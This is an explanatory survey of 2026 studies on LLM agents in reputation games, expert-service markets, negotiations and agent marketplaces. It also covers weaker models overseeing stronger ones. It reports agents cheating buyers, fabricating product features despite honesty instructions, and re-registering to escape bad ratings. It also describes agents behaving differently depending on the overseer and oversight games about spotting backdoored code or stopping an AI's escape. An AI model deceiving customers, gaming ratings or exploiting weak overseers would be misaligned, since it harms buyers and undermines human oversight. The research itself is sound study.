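*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared reputation with repeated play among six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. Each model was prompted to maximise its own points. The four games were the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the traveler's dilemma and the trust game. In the traveler's dilemma, each player names a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both players receive that price. Otherwise, both receive the lower price, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other, so each player gains by slightly undercutting the other. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with the other, who simultaneously decides whether to share the returns.

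With repetition, a model plays the same partners every round. With reputation, it gets new partners each round and sees records of the last three rounds. The short record lists what an agent and its partners did, and the long record adds what those partners had done before. After each round, there is an 80% chance of another round. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0% is what they would get if everyone defected and 100% if everyone cooperated.

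| Game | Played once | Same partners | New partners, short record | New partners, long record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10% | 77% | 41% | 36% |
| Public goods | 3% | 33% | 17% | 10% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 6% | 36% | 4% | 2% |
| Trust game | 9% | 89% | 67% | 43% |
| Average | 7% | 59% | 32% | 23% |

Reputation did worse than repetition in all four games, and in the traveler's dilemma it was no better than playing once. In theory, reputation should be enough to sustain cooperation, because defecting loses more points than it gains. A player that defects on a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma gains 1 point. If its next three partners see this and defect in return, it loses 1 point in each of those rounds. Allowing for the chance that the game ends first, the expected loss is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51, or about 1.95 points.

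Models cooperated less when they had the long record, although in theory it should help them interpret defections. Suppose agent A defects against agent B because B has cheated others. The short record shows A's defection but not B's past, so A looks like a cheat. The long record would also show B's cheating, which explains why A defected. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the extra history, or the way they presented it, hurt cooperation more than it helped.

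The models also cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no history. They defected against recent defectors 80% to 100% of the time, so they punished bad conduct but didn't reward good conduct. Tewolde and colleagues tentatively suggest that reputation had a weak effect because agents may get away with defecting more easily when their partners keep changing. They add that a few uncooperative agents may be enough to spoil cooperation for everyone, because all the others have to judge each dispute correctly. The models' reasoning partly fits this explanation. They discussed uncertainty about other players in 58% of their decisions under reputation and never mentioned repaying others in kind, though they occasionally mentioned it when they had a fixed partner.

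In Chen's point-splitting game, most OpenAI models preferred a generous outsider to a stingy insider, but the outsider had been generous to the model itself. Models may respond more readily to how an agent has treated them than to how it has treated others.

Timing could also explain part of the result. Agents lack a history only in the first round, so comparing agents with no history to recent cooperators also means comparing the first round to later ones. By the later rounds, a model may have met several defectors and become less likely to cooperate with anyone. A fairer test would show models a blank record and a cooperative one in the same round.

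A decline in cooperation after the first round could also explain why the models did worse in the prisoner's dilemma when another round was more likely. With the short record, they achieved 54% of the possible gain when the chance of another round was 70%, but only 32% when it was 90%, even though a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. Tewolde and colleagues weight each round by the chance of reaching it, so the first round makes up about 30% of the score when that chance is 70%, but little more than 10% when it is 90%. If cooperation declines after the first round, the score will therefore be lower at 90% even if the models ignore the chance of another round.

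### Buyers that look at prices rather than incentives

A seller's record protects a buyer only if the buyer acts on it. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) studies markets for expert services, such as medical or legal advice, where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. Four sellers compete for four buyers, and all eight agents run on GPT-5.1. Each buyer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem and doesn't know which. A big treatment costs the seller $6 and solves either problem, while a small one costs $2 and solves only small problems. A solved problem is worth $10 to the buyer, and a buyer that stays out of the market gets $1.60.

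The seller always diagnoses the problem correctly, but it can give a small treatment for a big problem (under-treatment), give a big treatment for a small problem, or charge for a big treatment after giving a small one. In one version of the market, sellers have to charge for the treatment they give, so a buyer can work out a seller's incentives from its prices. A seller that charges $4 for the small treatment and $7 for the big one makes $2 on the first and $1 on the second, so it earns more by giving everyone the small treatment. That would solve the buyer's problem half the time, for an average gain of $5 − $4 = $1, less than the buyer would get by staying out.

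In single-round markets, sellers with no stated goal charged these prices on average, and every buyer bought from them. Sellers told to maximise their own payoff charged $5 and $9 on average, and no buyer bought from them. At those prices they would make $3 on either treatment and have no reason to under-treat, but many planned to cheat anyway, so the buyers were right to stay away. Erlei and Meub suggest that the buyers didn't trust sellers who would lose nothing by cheating. The buyers may simply have been avoiding high prices, which would explain their choices in both cases.

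Erlei and Meub tested a private form of reputation in longer markets of 16 rounds. In some markets, sellers kept the same label throughout, so each buyer could track its own dealings with them. In others, the labels were shuffled every round. Buyers never saw how a seller had treated anyone else, but their own records should still have been very informative. Since the diagnosis is always right and the big treatment always works, one unsolved problem proves that the seller under-treated. A seller that always gives the small treatment will leave half its buyers' problems unsolved on their first visit.

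The table shows how often sellers under-treated big problems. The human figures come from an earlier laboratory experiment with nearly the same set-up.

| Sellers | Free pricing, no reputation | Free pricing, reputation | Must charge for treatment given, no reputation | Must charge for treatment given, reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% | 53% | 36% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 100% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
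| GPT-5.1, maximise own payoff | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, care only about fairness | 2% | 5% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1, maximise joint payoff | 6% | 3% | 3% | 13% |

Human sellers cheated less when buyers could recognise them. GPT-5.1 sellers with no stated goal showed this effect only under free pricing, and those told to maximise their own payoff cheated almost every time in all four versions of the experiment. The GPT-5.1 sellers' instructions affected how often they cheated far more than whether buyers could identify them.

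The sellers had little reason to change, because buyers kept returning once prices were low enough. With free pricing, reputation and sellers that maximised their own payoff, the four buyers earned a total of $55 over the 16 rounds, compared with the $102 they would have earned by staying out. Buyers also tended to choose the cheapest seller. Each seller that attracted any business had about three of the four buyers, compared with about 1.5 in the human markets.

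Erlei and Meub report that the effect of reputation on buyers' total income depended on the sellers' goal. Under free pricing, adding reputation lowered income from $160 to $55 when sellers maximised their own payoff, and raised it from $103 to $184 when sellers had no stated goal. The fall can't be due to a change in honesty, because the payoff-maximising sellers under-treated every big problem with or without reputation, and the average price paid was nearly the same ($3.95 and $4.11). When big problems always go unsolved, a buyer benefits only if its problem is small. The reported incomes imply that small problems made up about 70% of purchases without reputation and about half with it, so the fall probably comes mostly from this change in the mix of problems. With sellers that had no stated goal, under-treatment dropped from 100% to 87%, which is too little to explain the full rise in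 income. The changes in income are therefore weak evidence that reputation either helps or harms buyers.

### Accurate trust without more agreement

Agents can fail to benefit from a record even when they read it correctly. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) ran repeated negotiations among five parties, such as a company with a proposed project, the ministry that might fund it and the local communities. A deal covered five issues with four options each, and needed the support of four parties. One party secretly wanted the talks to fail, but gave plausible public reasons for its objections.

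After each negotiation, every agent scores how much it trusts each of the others. Only these scores, not the transcript, carry over to the next negotiation. The researchers compared three scoring methods. In one, the agent counts good and bad acts, and a fixed formula converts the counts into a score. In another, it follows a rubric of five measures, such as how often a party cast a deciding vote against a deal. In the third, it chooses its own criteria.

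The agents identified the saboteur within a few negotiations, and the count-based method did so reliably in every condition. But agents given trust scores without guidance on how to use them didn't reach significantly more agreements than agents with no scores. With explicit guidance, the scores raised the agreement rate by up to 23 percentage points.

Sarker and colleagues call the unused value of the scores the trust–agreement gap:

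gap = highest agreement rate possible with the same model and scores − actual agreement rate

Nobody can test every instruction to find the highest rate, but any instruction that raises the rate gives a minimum for the gap. If agents agree 50% of the time when given only the scores and 65% of the time when also given advice on using them (invented figures), the gap is at least 15 points.

The voting rule may explain why knowing the saboteur's identity might not be enough. If the saboteur votes against every deal the others propose, a deal passes only if all four honest parties accept it, and each has its own minimum terms. Knowing who the saboteur is mainly helps an honest proposer, which can ignore the saboteur's demands and design a deal for the other three. The scores are less useful to voters because each voter saw only its score for the current proposer. When an honest party made the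 proposal, voters had no score for the saboteur in front of them to help them discount its objections.

A higher agreement rate isn't always better for an agent's owner. GPT-5.4 Mini without reasoning reached agreement in 99.5% of baseline negotiations, but the rate of invalid agreements, in which a party accepted less than it would have got from no deal, was 67.8%. With reasoning, the agreement rate was 95.5% and the invalid agreement rate was 14.7%. An agent that trusts its counterparts too readily could raise its agreement rate by accepting bad deals.

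### Telling dishonesty from lack of skill

None of these experiments tested whether agents can use a record to judge skill. A record of skill would be harder to interpret because a bad outcome could have more than one cause. In the market for expert services, one unsolved problem proved that the seller had cheated. Suppose instead, with invented figures, that half the sellers cheat by giving every big problem the small treatment, while the other half are honest but give it to 20% of big problems because they misdiagnose them. An unsolved problem is then five times as likely to come from a cheat as from an honest seller, so there is an 83% chance that the seller is a cheat. If honest sellers misdiagnose half of big problems, the chance falls to 67%.

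A buyer that only wants its problem solved can avoid a seller that misdiagnoses it, whether the seller is lying or mistaken. But a platform needs to know which it is to choose a remedy, because a deposit discourages lying but can't make an honest seller better at diagnosis.

Hard bargaining can also look like sabotage. In negotiations run by Sarker and colleagues, some honest agents were hard bargainers, which held out for more than their minimum terms. Such an agent may reject many reasonable offers, as a saboteur does. Its counterparts can't see its private goals, so a low trust score could mean either that it is trying to wreck the talks or that it is bargaining well for its owner.

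## What an agent marketplace should reveal about its traders

Banks have to check who their customers are, and lenders use credit scores to judge whether a stranger will repay. "Know Your Agent" schemes would extend both practices to AI agents. A marketplace that adopts such a scheme has to decide what to check and how much to show other traders, who may use the information to avoid bad agents or to exploit weak ones.

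### What the schemes check

*KYAPay Token* (Agarwal and Jones, 2026) specifies a signed digital pass that an agent presents to a website or to another agent. Before issuing the pass, a company verifies the person or firm behind the agent, much as a bank would, and the platform that runs it. The pass identifies the owner, the platform and the agent. To help settle disputes, the issuer must keep records of how it verified each party, which personal details the owner agreed to disclose and which passes it issued. According to *Using KYAPay Tokens* (Agarwal, Jones and Thumma, 2026), the pass should answer the question "did a verified human authorize this agent?"

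The specification is still a draft, but some companies already use it. Skyfire, the company behind it, says the credit-reporting firm Experian has built its own Know Your Agent framework on these passes.

The pass's standard fields don't include the agent's model or skill level, although issuers may add fields. By default, the pass also omits the owner's name and gives the owner a different identifier at each merchant. This protects the owner's privacy but makes it harder for merchants to pool what they know about a dishonest owner without the issuer's help.

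De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) propose something closer to a credit score in *ERC-8004*. Their standard uses Ethereum, a public blockchain (a shared ledger that no single company controls), and has three registries: agents' identities, customer feedback and independent checks of agents' work. Anyone can register an agent without proving who they are, and the owner can transfer the agent's identity and its record to someone else. A later version, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, includes a warning that the registry can't guarantee that an agent's advertised capabilities work. In the online discussion of the standard, a developer objected that an agent's identity doesn't include its language model, even though changing the model can greatly change how the agent behaves.

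### Whether an agent can have a reputation

The developer's objection is part of a broader argument against rating agents at all. A rating is useful if past conduct predicts future conduct and if a bad rating hurts whoever earned it. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) argues that neither is true of agents. It lists eight conditions for a working reputation system, including a lasting identity, stable behaviour, memory, sensitivity to punishment and difficulty starting again under a new name. People roughly meet these conditions because each person has one body. An agent is a combination of a model, a prompt, tools and a memory, and its operator can swap any of them without changing its name.

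An operator can therefore keep a good name and replace the agent behind it, or drop a bad name and start again. Someone else can copy a well-rated agent, alter the copy and benefit from the resemblance. In their view, punishing the agent doesn't help much either. A model's weights stay fixed while it is in use, so it doesn't learn from a bad rating, and the operator can wipe any lesson stored in its external memory.

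Hu and colleagues propose replacing ratings with constraints and monitoring. Cryptography would tie an agent's identity to its exact configuration, and any change to the model, prompt, tools or memory would trigger a new evaluation and reset the agent's reputation. Software would check the agent's actions against its declared specification while the agent worked, and restrict or shut down the agent if it deviated.

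If a marketplace reset an agent's reputation after every change to its configuration, an agent that saved a note after each deal would never build up a record, and a dishonest seller could clear its record by rewording its prompt. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that how finely to define a configuration is an open question.

The best reply to Hu and colleagues' argument is to attach reputation to the agent's owner, who outlasts any configuration and can lose money. They accept that this works for today's services, whose operators are identifiable, but expect it to fail as agents delegate to other agents, because the person held responsible may have little control and some agents may have no owner at all. These problems are also a reason to require a verified owner, as Agarwal and Jones do. Hu and colleagues explain that companies can have reputations because the people behind them bear the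 consequences, and the same is true of an agent with a known owner.

Holding the owner responsible gives them a reason to behave well, but even an honest owner makes the agent's record misleading by switching to a cheaper model.

### A rating that outlasts the model

The beta rating, a standard formula for online reputation, shows how misleading a record can become:

rating = (good deals + 1) / (good deals + bad deals + 2)

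The added numbers give a newcomer a rating of 0.5. A seller with 48 good deals and no bad ones has a rating of 49/50, or 0.98. Suppose its owner then replaces its model with one that fails 30% of the time. After ten more deals, seven of them good, its rating is still 56/60, or 0.93. Hu and colleagues point out that the formula assumes a seller's chance of success never changes.

The table compares this rating with two alternatives. In one, each new deal reduces the weight of all earlier deals by 10%. In the other, the platform detects the new model and resets the record. The figures assume that failures are evenly spread. An accurate rating would be 0.70.

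| Deals since the swap | Full record | Fading record | Record reset at the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 90 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

With the full record, the rating falls to 0.80 only after 90 deals, 27 of them bad. The fading record gets close to the truth within about ten deals, even if nobody knows about the swap. But bad conduct fades as quickly as good conduct, and even a perfect seller can't get above 0.92. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) proposes a beta rating with this kind of decay for agents.

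### False identities and sham trades

Newcomers start with a rating of 0.5, so any seller with more bad deals than good ones can improve its rating by registering again. GPT-4o sellers often did this in Lei and colleagues' simulated market, even though it gained them nothing there. A market with free identities must therefore either distrust every newcomer or let cheats return. One owner can also create many identities that praise each other (a Sybil attack).

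*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the Ethereum standard's registries on three blockchains from their launch in early 2026 until May 13. Owners had registered more than 170,000 agents, but only 3% to 15% of them, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file and a working service. Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers as coordinated false identities. Without those reviewers' feedback, 16% of rated agents on Ethereum had no valid feedback left, compared with 78% and 87% on the other two blockchains.

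Faking a reputation cost a median of $0.055 on Ethereum and less than half a cent elsewhere. Even if that price buys only one rating, faking the 48 good deals in the example would cost $2.64 on Ethereum. The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can use a second account to get around this.

Requiring proof of payment with each rating would help only a little, because an owner could buy from itself and get the money back. A commission would make these sham trades more expensive. If the commission were 5%, 48 sham trades of $20 each would cost the owner $48 in total. The commission would also raise costs for honest traders.

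Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model when an agent does better by cheating and starting again. In simplified form, cheating pays if:

gain from cheating now > future income lost with the old identity + cost of restarting + deposit lost

Suppose, with invented figures, that a seller expects to earn $500 under its current name and $350 under a new one, and that restarting costs $10. If it can keep $300 of its customers' money by cheating, it gains more than the $160 it loses by starting over. A deposit of over $140 would make cheating unprofitable. A good reputation attracts more business, which gives the seller more to steal as well as more to lose, so it doesn't necessarily make the seller safer. Gatta and colleagues also point out that deposits raise the cost of honest work and can affect how much effort a seller puts into quality.

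### Penalties without knowing who lied

A platform often can't check whether a seller's claims are true and can rely only on customers' complaints. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a penalty for this situation. They tested it in simulated markets in which 30 agents wrote listings for products from real catalogues. Under pressure to compete, the agents made up product features at rates of 63% to 80%, even when instructed to be honest. When shown an honest listing and one with a made-up feature, all four models tested as buyers chose the false one at least 80% of the time.

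After each round, the platform lowers a seller's rating, which runs from 0 to 1, by:

penalty = c × (1 + 3.6 × rating) × (complaint rate − 7.5%)

The platform chooses c, which sets the overall severity of penalties. Sellers are not penalised if fewer than 7.5% of customers complain, because about 5% of satisfied customers complain by mistake. If 15% complain, a seller rated 0.98 loses about 0.34c, while one rated 0.5 loses 0.21c. Yang and colleagues penalise trusted sellers more because buyers check their claims less, so each lie produces fewer complaints. The beta rating penalises them less, because a long clean record dilutes new complaints. But the number that sets how much the penalty rises with a seller's rating, 3.6, comes from an assumption about how much less buyers check, not from data.

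Honest sellers kept all their sales under this penalty, compared with 96% under the beta rating and 91% under a strong flat penalty. The penalty also gave the best combined result for buyers and honest sellers with all four models. A platform using it would probably catch the seller with the swapped model sooner than one using the beta rating, although a platform that sees only complaints can't tell a lie from an honest failure.

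These experiments also show that agents can respond to punishment if their operators give them a reminder and a memory. The penalty alone barely changed how much sellers lied, but they lied far less when a fall in their rating also came with a note to reconsider what might have caused it. With the lesson saved in memory, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two open-weight models and by 17 and 34 points in GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with sellers that got a generic note and no penalty. Even without the reminder and memory, the penalty protects buyers by steering sales away from low-rated sellers.

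Yang and colleagues didn't test groups of sellers working together. A rival with many false identities could file false complaints against an honest seller, whose high rating would then make the penalty larger.

### When more information makes trade worse

Showing traders information about each other may do harm, even if the platform can verify all of it. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in three kinds of trade and varied what each agent knew about the others. In their auction, three buyers and three sellers each submit a single price. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. A pair trades if the bid is at least as high as the asking price.

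Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 94.6% of the possible gains from trade when they saw only how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost, but 64.1% when they saw the exact values and costs. The figure fell from 97.4% to 62.1% for Grok 4.7 but only from 93.6% to 92.0% for Claude Sonnet 5. The auction still paired the right buyers and sellers, but each side tried to take too much of the gain. For example, if a buyer values an item at $80 and the seller's cost is $40, agents who see only the rankings might bid $65 and ask for $55, so they trade. If both can see the $40 gain and each tries to take most of it, the buyer might bid $50 while the seller asks for $70, and the trade fails.

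More information helped in some cases and hurt in others. In a game where two agents swapped two kinds of goods, exact values lowered GPT-6 Sol's share of the possible gains from 97.7% to 90.8% but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%. With ten kinds of goods, where good swaps are harder to find, nine of the ten models did better with exact values. In auctions, all six pairings of different models that Erdogan and colleagues tried did worse with full information, by 4.9 to 14.6 points.

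These experiments disclosed what goods were worth to each trader, but not how skilled the traders were. A skill label could have a similar effect if agents demanded more from counterparts labeled weak, or the opposite effect if they demanded less from those labeled strong. Nobody has tested this in these markets.

Erdogan and colleagues also gave the exact values to a mediator that proposed deals for both sides to accept or reject. The results were close to the best possible, whereas agents negotiating directly over the same goods did better with less information. A platform can therefore improve deals by using information that would make them worse if the traders had it.

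### Four policies compared

The ruby example from the first section shows who would gain if a marketplace disclosed skill. The buyer values the ruby at $75 and can pay $60 or offer $40. Only a weak seller would accept $40, so the lower offer is better for the buyer if fewer than 57% of sellers are strong.

| Strong sellers in the market | Skill level | Weak seller gets | Strong seller gets | Buyer's average gain |
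|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Hidden | $40 | No sale | $17.50 |
| 50% | Shown | $40 | $60 | $25.00 |
| 70% | Hidden | $60 | $60 | $15.00 |
| 70% | Shown | $40 | $60 | $21.00 |

Buyers gain from disclosure in both markets. When half the sellers are strong, disclosure also saves sales that hard bargaining would have lost, and nobody is worse off. In the market where 70% are strong, each weak seller loses $20 because it can no longer pass for a strong one. The example assumes that sellers don't change their asking prices, but Erdogan and colleagues' results cast doubt on that.

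A marketplace could also hide the model, show only its name, or give both sides equally capable agents.

| Policy | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the model | Weak bargainers, little-known makers | Buyers who need a competent seller, strong agents that can't prove their skill |
| Show its name | Famous makers, buyers with no other evidence | New or retrained models, weak models with recognisable names |
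| Show a verified skill level | Strong agents from any maker, their customers | Weak bargainers |
| Guarantee equal agents | Owners who would have had the weaker agent | Owners who would have had the stronger agent |

Hiding which model an agent uses prevents other agents from targeting it by model name, but doesn't remove differences in skill. Owners with weaker agents got worse prices in Anthropic's market, even though the agents apparently had no labels identifying each other's models. A platform that hides models from counterparts could still tell owners privately how their own agent compares with the others.

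Showing names is probably the worst of the four policies, though it is the easiest to introduce. A name doesn't reveal whether someone has retrained a small model to bargain well. In Del Giudice and colleagues' experiments, family names also split groups that had worked well without them.

A verified skill level is more informative, but someone has to verify it. *The Agent Economy* (2026) suggests watermarks that prove which model an agent runs, and statements from third parties that have seen its work. Those third parties could be false identities too, and a test result goes out of date when the agent's owner changes its model. Skill also varies by task, so one overall level could mislead. *AgentReputation* (2026) proposes records that depend on the context and on how the work was verified.

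Whether a marketplace should reveal an agent's skill depends mostly on the kind of skill. Customers need to know whether a seller can do the work it offers, and that information helps good sellers win business. They don't need to know how easily the seller gives way on price, which would mainly help them exploit it. A marketplace could therefore publish verified results for the work and share any measure of bargaining skill only with the agent's owner.

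A marketplace could address the skill gap by guaranteeing both sides equally capable agents. In Anthropic's market, two strong agents traded at almost the same price as two weak ones. But equally capable agents don't always split the gain from a trade evenly. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' bargaining games, one side made a single offer that the other could only accept or refuse, and both knew the buyer's exact value and the seller's exact cost. Among completed deals between two copies of GPT-5.1, sellers took 97.3% of the gain when they made the offer and 0.4% when the buyer did. A platform would therefore also have to alternate who goes first, or choose at random. It could keep the agents equal by supplying them itself, as Anthropic did, but on the open web it would be hard to stop an owner from taking advice from a stronger model.

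## When a weaker model reviews a stronger one's work

A marketplace that publishes verified results needs an overseer, which is a model or person that checks another model's work and can accept it, reject it or pass it to someone else. The cheapest overseer is often a smaller model than the author. A weak overseer that sees a famous author's name may check the work too little, and a strong author that recognises a weak overseer's name may adapt its work to what that overseer will miss.

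### When to accept code without testing it

Suppose that testing a piece of code takes 3 minutes and accepting a bug costs 2 hours. If the chance of a bug is p, accepting the code untested costs 120p minutes on average. Skipping the test is therefore worthwhile only if:

120 × p < 3, or p < 2.5%

This assumes that the test always finds the bug and that fixing it then costs nothing.

A reviewer can also read the code before deciding whether to test it. If the reviewer spots a share d of bugs and never sees one that isn't there, then finding nothing wrong lowers the chance of a bug from p to p(1 − d) / (1 − pd). Under the same assumptions, the table shows how high p can be for an author's code before the reviewer should test even code that looks fine.

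| Share of bugs the reviewer spots by reading | Highest bug rate at which it can skip the test |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 4.9% |
| 80% | 11.4% |
| 95% | 33.9% |

A weak reviewer should test nearly everything, unless it has good evidence that the author hardly ever makes mistakes. A famous name is rarely evidence of that, and wrongly trusting one loses much more time than rightly trusting one saves. Suppose a reviewer that can't read code at all estimates an author's bug rate at 2%. Skipping the test saves 0.6 minutes on average if that estimate is right, but loses 9 minutes if the true rate is 10%. To break even, the reviewer would have to be right about such authors 94% of the time.

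### The same code under different names

The experiment in which gpt-oss-120b was most suspicious of "an external assistant" used these costs. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 100 short Python programs, each in a working version and a version with one bug. The results cover the 63 programs that the experimenter or an AI agent had checked. Three open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, chose whether to merge (accept) or test each version. Only the submitter's name changed. The experimenter measured the probability each model gave to "merge" rather than "test".

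The table shows the results for Qwen with the instructions in three languages. The changes are averages over working and buggy code.

| Qwen's probability of merging | English | Polish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working code, no name | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Buggy code, no name | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Change with a meaningless name | +0.077 | −0.021 | −0.031 |
| Change with "Claude Opus 4.6" | +0.189 | +0.031 | +0.080 |
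| American makers' names minus Chinese makers' names | +0.027 | −0.012 | −0.039 |

In English, naming Claude Opus 4.6 raised Qwen's average probability of merging from about 0.13 to 0.31. A meaningless name had about two-fifths of that effect, so only the remaining 0.112 was specific to Opus. Even for that part, Qwen was probably reacting to the word "Claude" or "Opus" rather than drawing on knowledge of Opus 4.6, since the experimenter notes that the reviewers' training data ended too early to cover models from 2025 or 2026. In English, every Claude name raised Qwen's probability of merging more than any Qwen name did, and Qwen's own family ranked last.

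This trust would have wasted time. Half the versions had a bug, so always testing would take 3 minutes per program. At the merge rates in the table, Qwen would have spent an average of about 8 minutes per program without names, mostly because of bugs it let through. With Opus's name, the average would have been about 19 minutes if the name raised the merge rate equally for working and buggy code.

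The language of the instructions mattered more than the name. Switching from English to Chinese raised the probability of merging unnamed code by 0.30 and reversed the effect of a meaningless name. Even if an operator removed every name, how readily the reviewer merged code would still depend on the language of its instructions.

The other reviewers responded differently to names. On average, gpt-oss-120b became more cautious with names from each of the 11 makers and with meaningless names, and the label "an external assistant" lowered its probability of merging by 0.20. It was least cautious with OpenAI's names and most cautious with Google's Gemma names, which changed 34 of its 126 decisions from merge to test. Gemma 4 31B trusted Mistral most, while gpt-oss ranked Mistral near the bottom. Each reviewer's ranking was fairly stable when the experimenter split the programs in half, but no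 two reviewers had clearly similar rankings. The comparisons with gpt-oss used only seven names, so they could have missed some agreement.

These results show that a name can change how much reviewers check identical code, but they are weak evidence about the best current reviewers. The experiment had only 63 programs, all by one author, and included no closed models. The reviewers answered with reasoning switched off. A model that could reason first might work out the 2.5% rule and conclude that almost no name justifies skipping a test.

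### How stronger graders respond to names

Closed models also respond to names, though not in a consistent direction. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had three closed models grade writing from 0 to 10 and changed only the filename, for example from "Document" to "Document_from_Claude". The first study used four texts that Popov had written without AI. The second used 90 texts by models from the same three makers.

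| Judge | Human texts: a rival's name instead of none | Human texts: own name instead of a rival's | AI texts: own family's writing, no name | AI texts: own name instead of a rival's, on own family's writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.02 | −0.04 | +0.34 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.28 | −0.10 | −0.28 | +0.02 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.18 | +0.05 | +0.55 | +0.16 |

Only Gemini clearly favoured its own name in both studies. Claude gave higher marks to human texts labelled as a rival's work, while Gemini gave them lower marks. For GPT and Gemini, the largest effects in the table appeared when they judged their own family's writing with no name attached, so masking names can't remove those effects.

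The effect of a name also varied widely between texts, which the averages don't show. A chapter of a popular book scored 0.56 points lower under Claude's own name than under a rival's, while an exam answer scored 0.75 points higher. A platform that tested its grader on a few documents could easily conclude that names had no effect, or get the direction of the effect wrong. Popov labelled texts with well-known product names, not as the work of stronger or weaker models, so the study doesn't show whether graders are more lenient with authors they think are skilled.

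Human reviewers provide some evidence on that point. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), 447 software engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code with different information about the author. Their opinions of both the code and its author changed with whether the author was described as junior or senior, but not with whether the author was said to have used AI. A label can also change how much effort reviewers put in. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked developers' eye movements and found that they spent up to 60% longer looking at complex code when it was labelled as AI-written.

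Even without labels, an overseer could recognise an author's style and judge the work by the author's reputation. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tested this with AI supervisors that watched agents work and could step in. All the failed runs came from three weaker agents and most of the successful ones came from Qwen 3.8 Flash, so a supervisor could have scored well by recognising Qwen and leaving it alone. That shortcut would have led to more false alarms on the weaker agents' successful runs than on Qwen's, but the supervisors raised false alarms on 8% of the weaker agents' successful runs and 18% of Qwen's. They were apparently judging the work, or at least not relying on that shortcut.

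### Authors that adapt to their overseer

There is less evidence that strong models take advantage of weak overseers. Choi and colleagues found that models often wrote more successful answers when they knew which model would judge them. In *Interactive Monitoring*, Shan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that agents behaved differently depending on whether questions seemed to come from an intern or a formal overseer, though the size of the difference is uncertain.

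Neither result shows an author exploiting a particular weakness in its overseer. To do that, the author would have to identify the overseer, know which errors it tends to miss and have some reason to let those errors through. The author may be able to tell who made the overseer from its written feedback, but models are poor at distinguishing between recent models from the same maker. If the prompt named the overseer, the author wouldn't need to infer its identity.

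A direct test would use the same overseer throughout but tell the author in some trials that the overseer was a weak model and in others that it was a strong one. If the author made more errors when told the overseer was weak, the experimenter could check whether those were errors weak models usually miss. More errors of every kind would suggest that the author was trying less hard, which would also be a problem but would not require any knowledge of the overseer.

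### How a skill gap affects oversight

A weak overseer may fail even if names have no influence on either side. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. Their games pit an overseer against an opponent that tries to get something past it. The overseer's chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

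If the ratings are equal, the overseer wins half the time. It wins 24% of the time if it is rated 200 points lower, and about 9% of the time if it is rated 400 points lower.

These ratings measure skill at one game in one role. A model 400 points weaker than its opponent in general may be much closer to it at a particular task, or further behind. Engels and colleagues therefore gave each model a general rating from a public leaderboard, and separate ratings as overseer and as opponent in each game. They then estimated how much the game ratings rise with general ability.

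Oversight could also be done in stages. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of an even stronger one. Every stage has to succeed. The table gives the projected chance of success when the final model is 400 points stronger in general capability than the first overseer, with the number of stages chosen to maximize that chance.

| Game | Overseer's task | Projected success |
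|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberate flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge that guesses at random is right half the time. The figure for code may be too pessimistic, because it is a projection made by extending fitted lines. In the games the models actually played, even the strongest opponents did not do significantly better than 50% against the weakest overseers. Stronger opponents also improved mainly at writing flawed programs that still worked, not at hiding the flaw.

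Adding stages helps only if the task favours the overseer. Suppose each extra point of general ability adds one point in both roles. If neither role has an advantage, an overseer facing a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time in one stage. Splitting the gap into two stages of 200 points lowers this to 24% × 24%, or about 6%. If overseers instead have a 400-point advantage at equal ability, one stage succeeds 50% of the time, two stages 58% and three stages 56%. Making work easier to check would therefore help more than adding stages.

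Most of these games involve deliberate deception, whereas a reviewer usually faces honest mistakes. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied the latter in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A stronger model solved coding or logic problems and argued for its answers, and a weaker judge decided whether each answer was right. In some runs, the judge also read a critic's view of the answer. The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's score. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

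| Author | Judge | Problems the author solves | Problems the judge solves | Change with a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
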